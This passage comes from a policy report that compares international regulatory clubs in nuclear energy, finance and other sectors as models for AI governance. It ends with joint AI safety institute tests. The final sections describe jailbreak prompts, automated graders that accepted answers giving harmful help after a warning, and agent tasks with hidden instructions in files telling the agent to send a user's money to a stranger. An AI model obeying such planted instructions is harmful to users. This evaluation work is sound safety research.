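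The convention had 98 parties in December 2025, including the European Atomic Energy Community. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2010) found that most member countries thought the convention strengthened safety. This is weak evidence because they were judging their own arrangement. Still, writing a report for critical readers probably makes a regulator examine its own plants more closely. The review schedule has also proved fragile. The parties are supposed to meet at least every three years, but they cancelled their 2020 meeting because of the pandemic and held no review between 2017 and 2023.

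### How the Swiss amendment became a declaration

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and about 160,000 people had to leave their homes. Switzerland responded in December 2013 by proposing a binding requirement that the design of new plants aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminated land outside the plant for a long time. A second sentence, the expensive part of the proposal, applied the same objectives to existing plants.

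At the next review meeting, in spring 2014, countries voted by a two-thirds majority to hold a conference on the proposal. The United States and Russia opposed it, according to diplomats quoted in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify an amendment, delaying the improvements it was meant to bring. Some diplomats also feared that a tougher convention would deter countries already reluctant to take full part in peer reviews. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought the resistance was mainly political and that many countries feared the cost of upgrading old plants.

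Cost probably divided the two sides. The European Union had adopted a similar objective for its members in July 2014, so its operators faced much of the expense regardless of the outcome in Vienna. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* cites industry estimates that French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones.

The conference met on 9 February 2015. The IAEA's *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland to amend the Convention* (2015) records that the parties could not reach consensus on the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration keeps the objective for new plants. For existing ones, it calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. Its principles guide governments "as appropriate",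 and it has no legal force.

In *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*, a news release from his agency, ENSI, Wanner called this outcome a success for Switzerland and for nuclear safety worldwide. But Bloomberg quotes him as saying that the goal of improving nuclear safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". Both views are partly right. Governments agreed to describe their upgrades of old plants in future reports, so other countries can press them about those upgrades, but no government has to make any particular upgrade.

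Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference, had warned that a "two tiered, two speed" system would be a clear loss. The Russian delegation made the same point in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation* (Berdennikov, 2015), and welcomed that the parties had not split. In practice, such a system already existed. Under the text published by EU Monitor, the EU's objective is binding for plants first licensed for construction after 14 August 2014 and is a reference point for timely improvements to older ones.

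European law had helped to change tanker design worldwide because tankers needed to enter European ports. A reactor in the United States or Russia never enters Europe, so the EU had no comparable way to spread its reactor rule.

### The regulators' club in Western Europe

The German Environment Ministry's *EU adopts amended directive on nuclear safety* traces the EU's nuclear safety objective to the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA), a club of the heads of national nuclear regulators. WENRA had ten members in 2000 and 17 by 2003, after it admitted regulators from central and eastern Europe.

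Between 2003 and 2006 WENRA wrote almost 300 "reference levels" for existing reactors, covering 18 subjects from staff training to fire protection. One country drafted the levels for each subject, mostly from IAEA standards, and the others revised them. A country could propose a stricter rule of its own if it already applied that rule to existing reactors. The group accepted these proposals by consensus or majority vote, so one reluctant regulator could not block them.

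Each country then reported whether its national rules required each level and whether all its plants had implemented it. Panels of regulators from other countries questioned the answers and could ask for more evidence. WENRA (2006) published the combined results.

| | Already in line | Justified difference | Gap to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| National rules | 55% | 4% | 41% |
| Practice at plants | 88% | 6% | 6% |

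Many operators were therefore following good practice that no formal rule required. WENRA still wanted rules, because it doubted that voluntary agreements with industry would survive organisational change and economic pressure. The same doubt applies to the safety policies that AI developers write for themselves.

The members promised to close the gaps by 2010, and regulators published national action plans. The Czech regulator, for example, had found its legislation at least partly inconsistent with 172 of 288 levels. WENRA (2011) reported considerable progress but said some countries would need a few more years. Regulators could draft new rules, but in many countries a government or parliament had to approve them. The work also took far more staff time than planned. WENRA attributes its progress to voluntary cooperation and mutual trust, though most members also belonged to the EU, which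 was making some nuclear safety rules binding in the same period.

WENRA revised the levels in 2014 to reflect the lessons of Fukushima, and again in 2020. WENRA (2023) compared how plants had implemented ten of the levels on severe accidents. Most countries had finished implementing them. Hungary still had to complete backup diesel generators that could survive extreme natural events, and Bulgaria and Czechia were still building equipment to cool molten fuel. The members checked one another's written answers but did not verify them at the plants.

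### Closing reactors as the price of EU entry

Western governments tried paying for nuclear safety in eastern Europe before they made it a condition of EU membership. In June 1993 Bulgaria accepted ECU 24 million (the ECU preceded the euro) for urgent repairs at its Kozloduy plant, and in return promised to close the two oldest reactors by the end of 1997 and the next two by the end of 1998. Van Oudenaren describes how the deal failed. Kozloduy's six reactors produced 45.5 percent of the country's electricity in 1994, and the state-owned operator put another ECU 57.8 million of its own into the upgrades. This spending made it even less willing to close the reactors, and by mid-1995 the government was backing away from its promise.

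EU membership was worth far more to Bulgaria than the repair money. After 1998 the EU demanded that Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia take specific steps towards closing reactors, on agreed timetables. WENRA's *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries* (2000) assessed the candidates' reactors for the EU. The table lists WENRA's judgements alongside the closure dates given by the European Commission (2011) and the World Nuclear Association's *Early Soviet Reactors and EU Accession*.

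| Reactors | WENRA's judgement in 2000 | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignalina 1 and 2, Lithuania | Could not realistically match Western European reactors of the same age | December 2004 and December 2009 |
| Kozloduy 1 to 4, Bulgaria | Had not reached an acceptable level | Two in December 2002, two in December 2006 |
| Bohunice V1, units 1 and 2, Slovakia | Could match them if engineers solved one remaining problem | December 2006 and December 2008 |

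All three countries kept their commitments. The EU shared the cost, contributing €2.85 billion between 1999 and 2013 according to WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. According to the European Court of Auditors (2016), the funding did not give the countries the right incentives to dismantle the reactors quickly and cheaply, and key projects ran late. The threat of exclusion could no longer speed up that work once the countries had joined the EU.

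The Bohunice closure is harder to justify on technical grounds. Slovakia had announced the closure dates before WENRA concluded that the reactors might be fixable. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, asks whether Western standards were the only sensible benchmark. A club that sets entry conditions can require more than its own experts consider necessary, and applicants have little power to object.

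The method also depends on the other country wanting to join. In 1993 Russia accepted Western money with safety conditions, which it soon broke. It had no prospect of joining the EU, and the aid was small compared with what its reactors needed.

### The operators' own clubs

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another's plants. INPO sends teams of experienced operators and keeps their findings confidential, so staff can admit mistakes without publicity.

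Chief executives see how their plants compare at an annual closed session where INPO ranks the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. An executive whose plant ranks near the bottom has to face colleagues who know that a failure there could damage them all.

Insurance gives that pressure a financial basis. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, every reactor operator contributes if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, argues that this made the utilities insurers of one another. INPO membership is voluntary in theory, but he says a plant outside it would find insurance almost impossible to get.

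Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of why INPO worked. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident anywhere would threaten the whole industry. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry develop shared norms and hold one another to them. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, Rees grouped the main lessons of Three Mile Island under management involvement, norms, learning from experience and professionalism.

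INPO had advantages that other industries may lack. Most American utilities were regional monopolies, so they could share lessons without helping a competitor, which would be harder for AI companies. A federal regulator could also shut any plant whose operator ignored its peers. Because INPO's reviews are secret, outsiders can't easily tell how much of the industry's improvement came from INPO and how much from that regulator.

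Operators extended the idea worldwide in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which arranges peer reviews between plants in different countries. According to Van Oudenaren, it also played a major part in pairing eastern European plants with Western ones in the 1990s. But no worldwide equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act makes a Japanese operator pay for an accident in France. WANO's reviews also had gaps. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi was a member, but before 2011 the reviews focused much more on how staff ran a plant than on its design, and the plant's main weakness was a sea wall that had been designed too low.

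### The suppliers' club and its exception for India

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974. It used items that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*. In 1975 seven countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. The two superpowers were rivals, but they had already begun to negotiate limits on their own weapons, and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

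The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines list the equipment and materials that members should control and the conditions a buyer must meet. Each government applies them through its own export licences. Since the early 1990s, the main condition has been that a country without recognised nuclear weapons must place all its nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. A supplier that ignored this rule would take orders away from the others, so each has a reason to follow it only if the rest do.

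Members decide by consensus, so each has a veto. Carnegie Endowment (2017) suggests that this requirement and the detail of the guidelines may discourage attempts to weaken the rules. But no member used its veto in 2008, when the group made its best-known exception at American urging. The exception allowed members to sell nuclear technology to India, which had never joined the NPT and was keeping its nuclear weapons.

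Supporters of the exception wanted to bring more of India's civilian reactors under inspection and draw a large country closer to the rules. Critics saw a double standard, because other states had given up the right to nuclear weapons and accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities, partly to gain access to this trade. India gained the access without giving up its weapons, which suggested that a sufficiently important country could hold out for an exception. World Politics Review's *NSG's India Waiver Highlights Flawed U.S. Approach* reports that in 2011 the group tightened its guidelines on technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which Indian media and opposition parties called a reversal of the 2008 decision.

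India has sought full membership since 2016. Carnegie Endowment (2016) found no clear consensus among members on whether to admit it or on what conditions. CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, still lists opposition from China and some European states among the obstacles. The 2008 exception also weakened the group's bargaining position, since India can already buy reactors and fuel from members.

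### Why each country still licenses its own reactors

Regulators benefit from sharing the work of certifying an airliner because manufacturers build hundreds of nearly identical aircraft. Most existing reactors are closer to individual construction projects. *The challenge to harmonise safety requirements*, by the regulators' association WENRA, argues that plants meet safety requirements in different ways, and that judging them soundly takes detailed knowledge of each plant's design and operating culture. It also argues that each national regulator should have the power to act quickly on a new concern. Regulators have an interest in defending their own authority, but the 737 MAX groundings support this last point.

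Safety also depends on the site. A reactor design that is safe beside a French river may need changes on an earthquake-prone coast, and people living nearby will expect their own government to be responsible for the plant's safety.

Small modular reactors could weaken this case. Their developers hope to build them in factories and sell the same design in many countries, which would be much harder if every regulator demanded changes. WENRA set up a group on small reactors in 2019, and its *Reactor Harmonisation Working Group (RHWG)* reports the group's conclusion that WENRA's safety objectives for new reactors also apply to small ones. Regulators therefore share an aim but can still disagree about whether a particular design achieves it.

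Some regulators have begun to review designs together. The French, Finnish and Czech authorities started a joint early review of a French small reactor in 2022. In September 2025 Britain and the United States agreed that their regulators should draw on each other's assessments of new reactors to speed up licensing. These arrangements resemble the way aviation regulators validate foreign aircraft, but they are much newer, and each country still issues its own licence.

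### Nuclear energy against the four tests

The results differ so much between arrangements that a single verdict would mislead.

| Arrangement | Specific rule? | Put into practice? | Who checks? | Influence on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | No | Varies, and hard to measure | Other governments, from reports | Few nuclear countries remain outside |
| WENRA levels | Often | Mostly, after delays | Other regulators, from written answers | Strong only on countries seeking EU entry |
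| INPO | Confidential | Yes, by American operators | Visiting teams of operators | Little direct influence |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | Through national export licences | No inspectors of its own | Strong on countries that need imports |

WENRA's reference levels vary in precision. One requires operators to retrain on a simulator for at least five days a year, which is easy to check. Another requires only that plants manage the threat from combustible gases. WENRA chose the general wording because its members use several kinds of reactor, and each kind needs different equipment. States drafting an AI standard for models built and distributed in different ways would face the same choice between a precise rule and one that fits every case.

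European regulators have also tracked each country's adoption of the levels every year since 2011 and published the results, which the convention does not require. A government that falls behind therefore has to explain the delay. National inspectors still do nearly all the checking inside the plants.

WENRA's influence drops sharply outside the EU and its candidate countries. World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima* lists Armenia, Russia and Ukraine as observers at the time of the 2014 revision, a status that let them follow the work without committing to the reference levels. In March 2022 Russian forces occupied Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, and Ukraine could not finish installing filters there that would limit a radioactive release in a severe accident. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but it offers them only consultation.

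## What separates the clubs that held from those that split?

The arrangements for medicines, aviation, shipping and nuclear energy differ in almost every feature that a new club's designer might want to copy. In the nuclear column, "reactors" means the convention on reactor safety and "exports" means the suppliers' club.

| Feature | Medicines | Aviation | Shipping | Nuclear energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
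| Benefit withheld | Little beyond a vote on new rules | Landing rights, accepted certificates | Entry to ports | Reactors: none. Exports: nuclear technology |
| Who held market power | United States, Europe, Japan | United States, EU | European ports, with the United States acting separately | Reactors: no one. Exports: a few suppliers |
| How technical the rule was | Very | Very, except on pilots' behaviour | Mostly physical equipment | Reactors: broad principles. Exports: detailed lists |
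| Who checked | National regulators, plus a survey of the regulators | Partner regulators and ICAO auditors | Port inspectors | Reactors: other governments, from reports. Exports: each supplier |
| Industry's seat | Helps draft, but regulators adopt | No vote, but supplies the evidence | None | None, though operators run their own clubs |
| How members entered | Adopted core rules first | Negotiated after mutual assessment | Needed every member's consent and a good record | Reactors: ratified the convention. Exports: by consensus |
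| What strained it | Slow drafting, distrust of inspections | The 737 MAX crashes | The shadow fleet, Russia's war | Reactors: cost of upgrades. Exports: the exception for India |

No single factor explains which arrangements lasted. Medicines regulators withhold almost nothing from non-members and have worked together for 36 years. The nuclear suppliers withhold something valuable, yet they gave it to India without requiring the usual terms. In every industry, though, governments kept the power to act alone. A regulator can reject a drug, ground an aircraft, detain a ship or close a reactor even if the other members disagree.

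### Drezner's theory of great powers

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Drezner argues that the success of global rules depends mostly on whether the great powers want the same ones. He measures power by market size, and at the time only the United States and the European Union qualified as great powers. Companies that sell in a very large market have to follow its rules. They usually prefer one set of rules everywhere, so they have a reason to support the same rules abroad. In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, he writes that agreement among the great powers is both necessary and sufficient for effective global rules.

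Whether states agree depends on what each would gain and on its adjustment costs, the costs of changing its existing rules. Travellers would benefit from a single type of electrical socket, but no country will rewire its buildings to get one. Drezner expects the worst conflicts over land, labour and consumer products. People in those businesses can't easily move to another, so they fight harder over the rules.

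| Do the great powers agree? | How do other states respond? | Result | Drezner's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | They go along | Harmonised standard | Technical management of the internet |
| Yes | They resist | Club standard, which the powers press on the rest | Financial rules after the crises of the 1990s |
| No | They divide between the powers | Rival standards | Genetically modified crops |
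| No | They disagree as well | Sham standard | Internet content |

The United States and the EU wrote different rules for genetically modified crops, and neither could persuade the other to change. Each promoted its approach in friendly international forums. A sham standard is harder to recognise than this kind of split, because governments sign it. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala, in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), describes sham standards as too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect.

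Small states can block a rule in a body where everyone votes. Drezner thinks this seldom changes the result, because the great powers can move the matter to another forum. In 2001, for example, developing countries won a public health exception to the WTO's patent rules. The United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent protection than the WTO required. Ann Florini, replying in Cato Unbound (2007), says Drezner makes a useful point but badly overstates it by dismissing companies, campaigners and smaller states.

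### How well the theory fits the four industries

Medicines were well suited to a club-style agreement because the United States, Europe and Japan already had demanding rules and wanted to stop duplicating tests. That made it easy to agree on shared standards, which many other regulators later adopted.

Tankers fit too, since the worldwide rule on double hulls became much tighter once both large markets wanted it. The same two powers now disagree about charging ships for emissions, and the IMO has postponed its vote. This unfinished case is a useful test because it is easy to blame adjustment costs after an agreement has failed. If Drezner is right, a strict worldwide charge will fail unless one of the two changes its position.

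Nuclear energy fits this pattern less well. The EU and the United States took different approaches to old reactors, and governments settled for a non-binding declaration. The declaration resembles a sham standard, except that governments now have to explain their upgrades to one another. The suppliers' club is harder to explain by market size. The Soviet Union mattered little as a market for Western companies, but it could have sold reactors to any country that the other suppliers refused. A state's power over a rule can therefore come from what it sells as well as what it buys. For AI, measuring that power would mean counting the chips and models a state supplies as well as its customers.

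The theory explains the 737 MAX case least well, because governments can agree completely on a rule and still check compliance badly. After the crashes, the United States and the EU still wanted to accept each other's certificates, and their interests had hardly changed, but EASA had lost confidence in some of the FAA's work.

Florini's objection also has some merit. Drug companies helped draft the medicines guidelines, and Switzerland, a small market, got a diplomatic conference on reactor safety. Neither could make a great power accept a rule it opposed, but both influenced the final texts.

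### The Financial Action Task Force

Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites two clubs in finance as models for AI. One is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989 to combat the laundering of drug money and which later took on terrorist financing. Under its 40 Recommendations, countries should, among other things, make banks identify the real owner of an account and report suspicious transactions.

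The FATF chooses members largely for their financial weight. According to FATF (2022), its members were 37 jurisdictions and two regional organisations, and the member countries produced about 85 percent of the world's GDP. Nine regional bodies apply the same standards to most other countries. Its rules are a club standard in Drezner's sense, because a small group wrote them and then pressed everyone else to adopt them.

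Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious weaknesses may go on the "grey list" and agree to an action plan. To leave the list, it must complete all or nearly all of the plan and then host a visit (FATF, *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*). For the worst cases on the "black list", the FATF asks governments to take countermeasures. In October 2026 it called for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and for closer checks on transactions with Burma (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). It also took four countries off the grey list, including Bulgaria and Monaco. It warned Vietnam about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

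Countries that the FATF lists usually change their laws. By October 2024, it had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them had since made the necessary reforms and left the process, according to FATF figures in *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence agency.

Researchers disagree about how much an FATF listing hurts a country. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved money away from listed states, and that this pressure led many more states to outlaw terrorist financing. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, found that missing data had left only ten of 47 listed countries in the original calculation, which put the fall in bank liabilities at about 14 percent. When they included all 47,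 the estimate fell to about 2 percent, which could easily be chance. Banks consult many other lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients, so they may learn little from the FATF's judgement of a whole country.

Other studies do find harm. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) found a large fall in capital inflows. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Verastegui Lira, 2026) compared flows just before and after the FATF's announcements, which helps separate the effect of a listing from a country's other troubles. It found that grey-listing cut inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, depending on the method used. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. Countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list. The harm may be smaller than governments believe, but many have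 changed their laws to avoid it.

The new laws have done much less to change how companies behave. FATF found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012. But 97 percent of the 120 countries it had assessed were only low to moderately effective at preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. About half had adequate rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9 percent applied them effectively. FATF criticizes many countries for taking a "tick box" approach.

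Researchers have also tested the rules by posing as customers. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) covers more than 3,500 emails to firms in 178 countries that sell shell companies, which can hide their owners' identities. It reports that firms in tax havens obeyed the identification rules significantly more often than firms in OECD countries. The same researchers, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, later used their own shell companies to approach all the world's internationally connected banks (*Banking bad?*, 2024). Some of these companies looked like obvious risks for corruption or terrorist financing, but the banks barely distinguished them from harmless ones. In about a third of their requests for documents, the banks did not ask for proof of the real owner, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip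 with financial institutions* (2021).

The result for tax havens suggests that the club's pressure works better on outsiders than on its own members. Small havens have good reason to fear being listed, but the United States and large European countries have less, because they dominate the organisation that writes the lists.

It is even less clear that the lists reduce crime. A preliminary analysis in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that terrorism was still increasing in listed countries three years later. Those countries may have been growing more dangerous anyway, so the increase doesn't show that the reforms failed.

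### The Basel Committee

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) rich countries founded the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted international markets. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee*, the committee introduced its first capital rule in 1988 because large banks' financial cushions were shrinking as risks grew, and because banks in countries with lax rules had an unfair advantage.

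Capital is money that a bank's owners lose before its depositors lose anything. The 1988 rule required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary company loans, which were weighted at 100 percent, and $4 million for $100 million of home mortgages, which were weighted at 50 percent.

Virtually every country with active international banks adopted the rule, although the Basel Committee could not penalize outsiders. In 2001 the committee still had only 13 member countries, according to BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership* (2001). It now has members from 28 jurisdictions.

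The weak point was how assets were weighted for risk. From the late 1990s regulators let banks use their own models to measure some risks, and in 2004 they extended the practice. If a bank's model cut the average weight on a $100 million portfolio from 50 to 25 percent, the required capital fell from $4 million to $2 million without any change in the loans. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, many people stopped believing the ratios banks reported. The committee later found worrying variation in how banks calculated them. Although the rule was exact, banks did much of the measuring themselves, as AI developers do now.

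The committee responded with Basel III, which raised the requirements and later limited how far banks' models could reduce them. It also started peer reviews in 2012. NCAER's *Basel Committee at 50* notes that the committee had previously left implementation to each member's discretion. By 2016 it had reviewed every member's capital rules, and many members changed theirs to match the standard more closely. Peer review seems to work better for bank capital rules than for reactor safety, partly because reviewers compare national rules with a precise text.

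Even so, a powerful member can delay or dilute the standard. The committee finished Basel III in 2017, but the United States still hasn't adopted the final part. American regulators proposed rules in 2023, then withdrew them in March 2026 and issued new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new plan would lower banks' capital requirements by about 5 percent, whereas an earlier version might have raised them by 20 percent, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (中财网, 2026). *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026) pointed out that the new plan set no deadline. On 1 December, EconoTimes reported that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the rules (*Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). Banks had argued since the crisis that strict standards would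 slow growth, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In Drezner's terms, their opposition raised the adjustment cost for the United States.

### Conditions that recur, and those that rest on one case

| Condition | Where it helped | Exception or limit |
|---|---|---|
| No great power opposed the rule | Medicines, aircraft certification, tankers, money laundering | Agreement did not guarantee good checking |
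| The rule was precise | Medicines, aviation, ship inspection | Banks found room within a precise capital rule |
| Someone independent of the company checked | Ship inspection, medicine factories | Two aviation regulators missed the same fault |
| Members kept the power to act alone | All four industries | It also lets a large member weaken the Basel rules |
| Newcomers accepted the existing rules | Medicines, ship inspection, EU entry | The suppliers made an exception for India |

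The table omits excludable benefits because clubs need them only in some circumstances. The medicines guidelines and the first Basel rule spread widely without penalties for outsiders, probably because many regulators wanted such rules for their own purposes. Port bans, flight restrictions and FATF lists pressured governments that saw less reason to comply. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had the worst combination, since upgrades to old reactors were expensive and members had nothing to withhold. This pattern matches the joining inequality, in which a large benefit from a state's own compliance can replace pressure from the club.

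There is much less evidence for other conditions. Only the medicines club gives companies a formal part in drafting an international rule. American nuclear operators' shared liability for accidents has no close parallel in the other cases. Domestic laws in large markets forced stricter worldwide rules more than once, but only for tankers. Someone designing an AI club could try any of these, but success in one industry doesn't show that they would work in another.

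### Clubs that left no record

All these organisations survived long enough to publish reports and attract researchers. Clubs that governments discussed and dropped, or that lapsed after a few meetings, leave far fewer records. This selection bias can make a common feature look like a cause. Suppose governments attempted 100 clubs, 60 of them with a large market's support, and one fifth of each group survived. A historian who studied only the 20 survivors would find that 12 had this support and might conclude that it helped them survive, although clubs without it survived at the same rate.

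Many of the successes also followed a shock. The failure of Herstatt Bank, India's nuclear test, the Amoco Cadiz oil spill and Chernobyl each led governments to create or expand an arrangement. A shock is not always necessary or sufficient, though. Medicines regulators cooperated mainly to avoid duplicating work, and Fukushima led only to a declaration on reactor safety. A list of successful clubs also leaves out the disasters after which governments did nothing, so it may overstate how often shocks lead to agreements.

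The effects of long practice are just as hard to separate from those of good design. The European Union and the United States took 21 years to extend their agreement on medicine inspections to every EU country. The Basel Committee operated for 37 years before its members began reviewing one another. Officials in these clubs may have cooperated well because they had worked together for so long. A new AI club would have to build trust much faster.

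Comparing two attempts by the same governments reduces this bias. Bulgaria broke its promise to close old reactors when offered money for repairs, but kept a similar promise when offered EU membership. The agreement on medicine inspections worked only on the second attempt, after the FDA had observed European inspectorates at work. Climate clubs provide some of the missing failures, and those that demanded little and withheld no benefits have stayed weak. These comparisons don't remove the bias, but they support the idea that incentives and evidence of competence matter.

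### Shared values or shared interests

A shared interest can be enough for states to agree on a rule, as it was for the rival superpowers in the nuclear suppliers' club and for China when it joined the medicines club. States also don't need to trust another government to inspect its ships or refuse to sell it a reactor.

Relying on another state's checks requires trusting its regulator. The FAA and EASA each have to believe that the other will find faults in aircraft made in its own jurisdiction and report them honestly, even when this hurts a major domestic manufacturer. Independent courts and a free press make that easier to believe, because they can expose a regulator that hides faults. Yet the FDA still had to assess European inspectorates one by one, despite similar political values.

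## What shared AI standards have clubs of states produced so far?

Governments that test AI models began comparing their methods in November 2024, when the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced models. That is recent compared with aviation, where the US and EU regulators, the FAA and EASA, spent decades learning how far to trust each other's checks. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* lists ten members of the network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

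The network has produced a method for testing, and the G7 published a code of conduct in 2023 that AI developers can voluntarily promise to follow. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, opened an AI treaty for signature in 2024. The treaty will bind governments once enough of them ratify it. China is not a member of the network, the G7 or the Council of Europe.

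### Three governments test one model

Before the network's first meeting, officials from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested the same model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, to see whether they would get the same results. The exercise used three benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). One contained school maths problems, and another had questions about short passages, including some that the passages didn't answer. The third compared the model's performance across 14 languages, and only the American team ran it. None of the benchmarks measured a dangerous ability, and the first two were already too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

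| Tester | School maths, % correct | Reading questions, score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The gap in maths came from the testing software. The teams' programs extracted the model's answers in different ways and allowed it different amounts of text for its reasoning. After the three teams shared their code and fixed the problem, Singapore's score rose by more than six points.

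The gap in reading could not be fixed this way, because nobody had made a mistake. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining its instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability, and a shared rule restricted any model that scored above 80, the American result would have triggered the restriction but the British and Singaporean results would not. A standard that sets a test and a cutoff score therefore also has to specify how hard the tester should try to get the model's best performance.

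### Ten languages and their graders

The second exercise, published in February 2025 and led by Singapore, Japan and Britain, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property, and others were jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

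On average, human reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results were mostly slightly worse in other languages than in English. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

In the same exercise, a third model graded every answer, and speakers of each language then checked its grades. They disagreed with it on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers, 15 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. The most common cause was answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, which the grading model often accepted. A government that relied on automated grading alone would have overestimated the safety of the tested models.

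Because laws differ, even an accurately translated prompt may not test the same thing in every country. One prompt about copyright involved T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian reviewers pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

The United States played a small role this time. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the network's summary, credits it with input and analysis on a separate cybersecurity test, which Britain ran. Neither the full report on languages nor the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the United States as a participant.

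### Testing agents without the United States

The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. All the members except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so mistakes could not hurt anyone.

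Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group required care. In one of these tasks, the user asked the agent to post a list of tweets and had not noticed that one contained a password.

The better of the two agents passed 46 percent of the tasks on average, and the other passed 23 percent. These low scores partly reflect incompetence, because an agent could also fail a harmless task by not managing to operate its tools. This happened in about 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English. Each result also came from a single run, and a difference of two percentage points amounted to only about three tasks. The results are therefore more useful for learning how to test agents than for judging how dangerous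 these two were.

Two automated graders did worse than they had when grading chat. One disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 percent of tasks and the other on about 28 percent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*. The graders classified one task, moving money out of stolen accounts, as harmless.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran a second set of tests, in which two open models attempted hacking exercises. Doubling each model's limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) produced almost no extra successes. Increasing the randomness of their output reduced one model's success rate but hardly affected the other's. A standard that fixed a single randomness setting for every model could therefore underestimate some of them. The full report and the British summary give conflicting accounts of which model was sensitive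 to randomness. Outsiders can't rerun the test to settle the question, because the network did not name either model.

| Exercise | American role | Members with a documented role in running models |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Joint leader | United States, Britain, Singapore |
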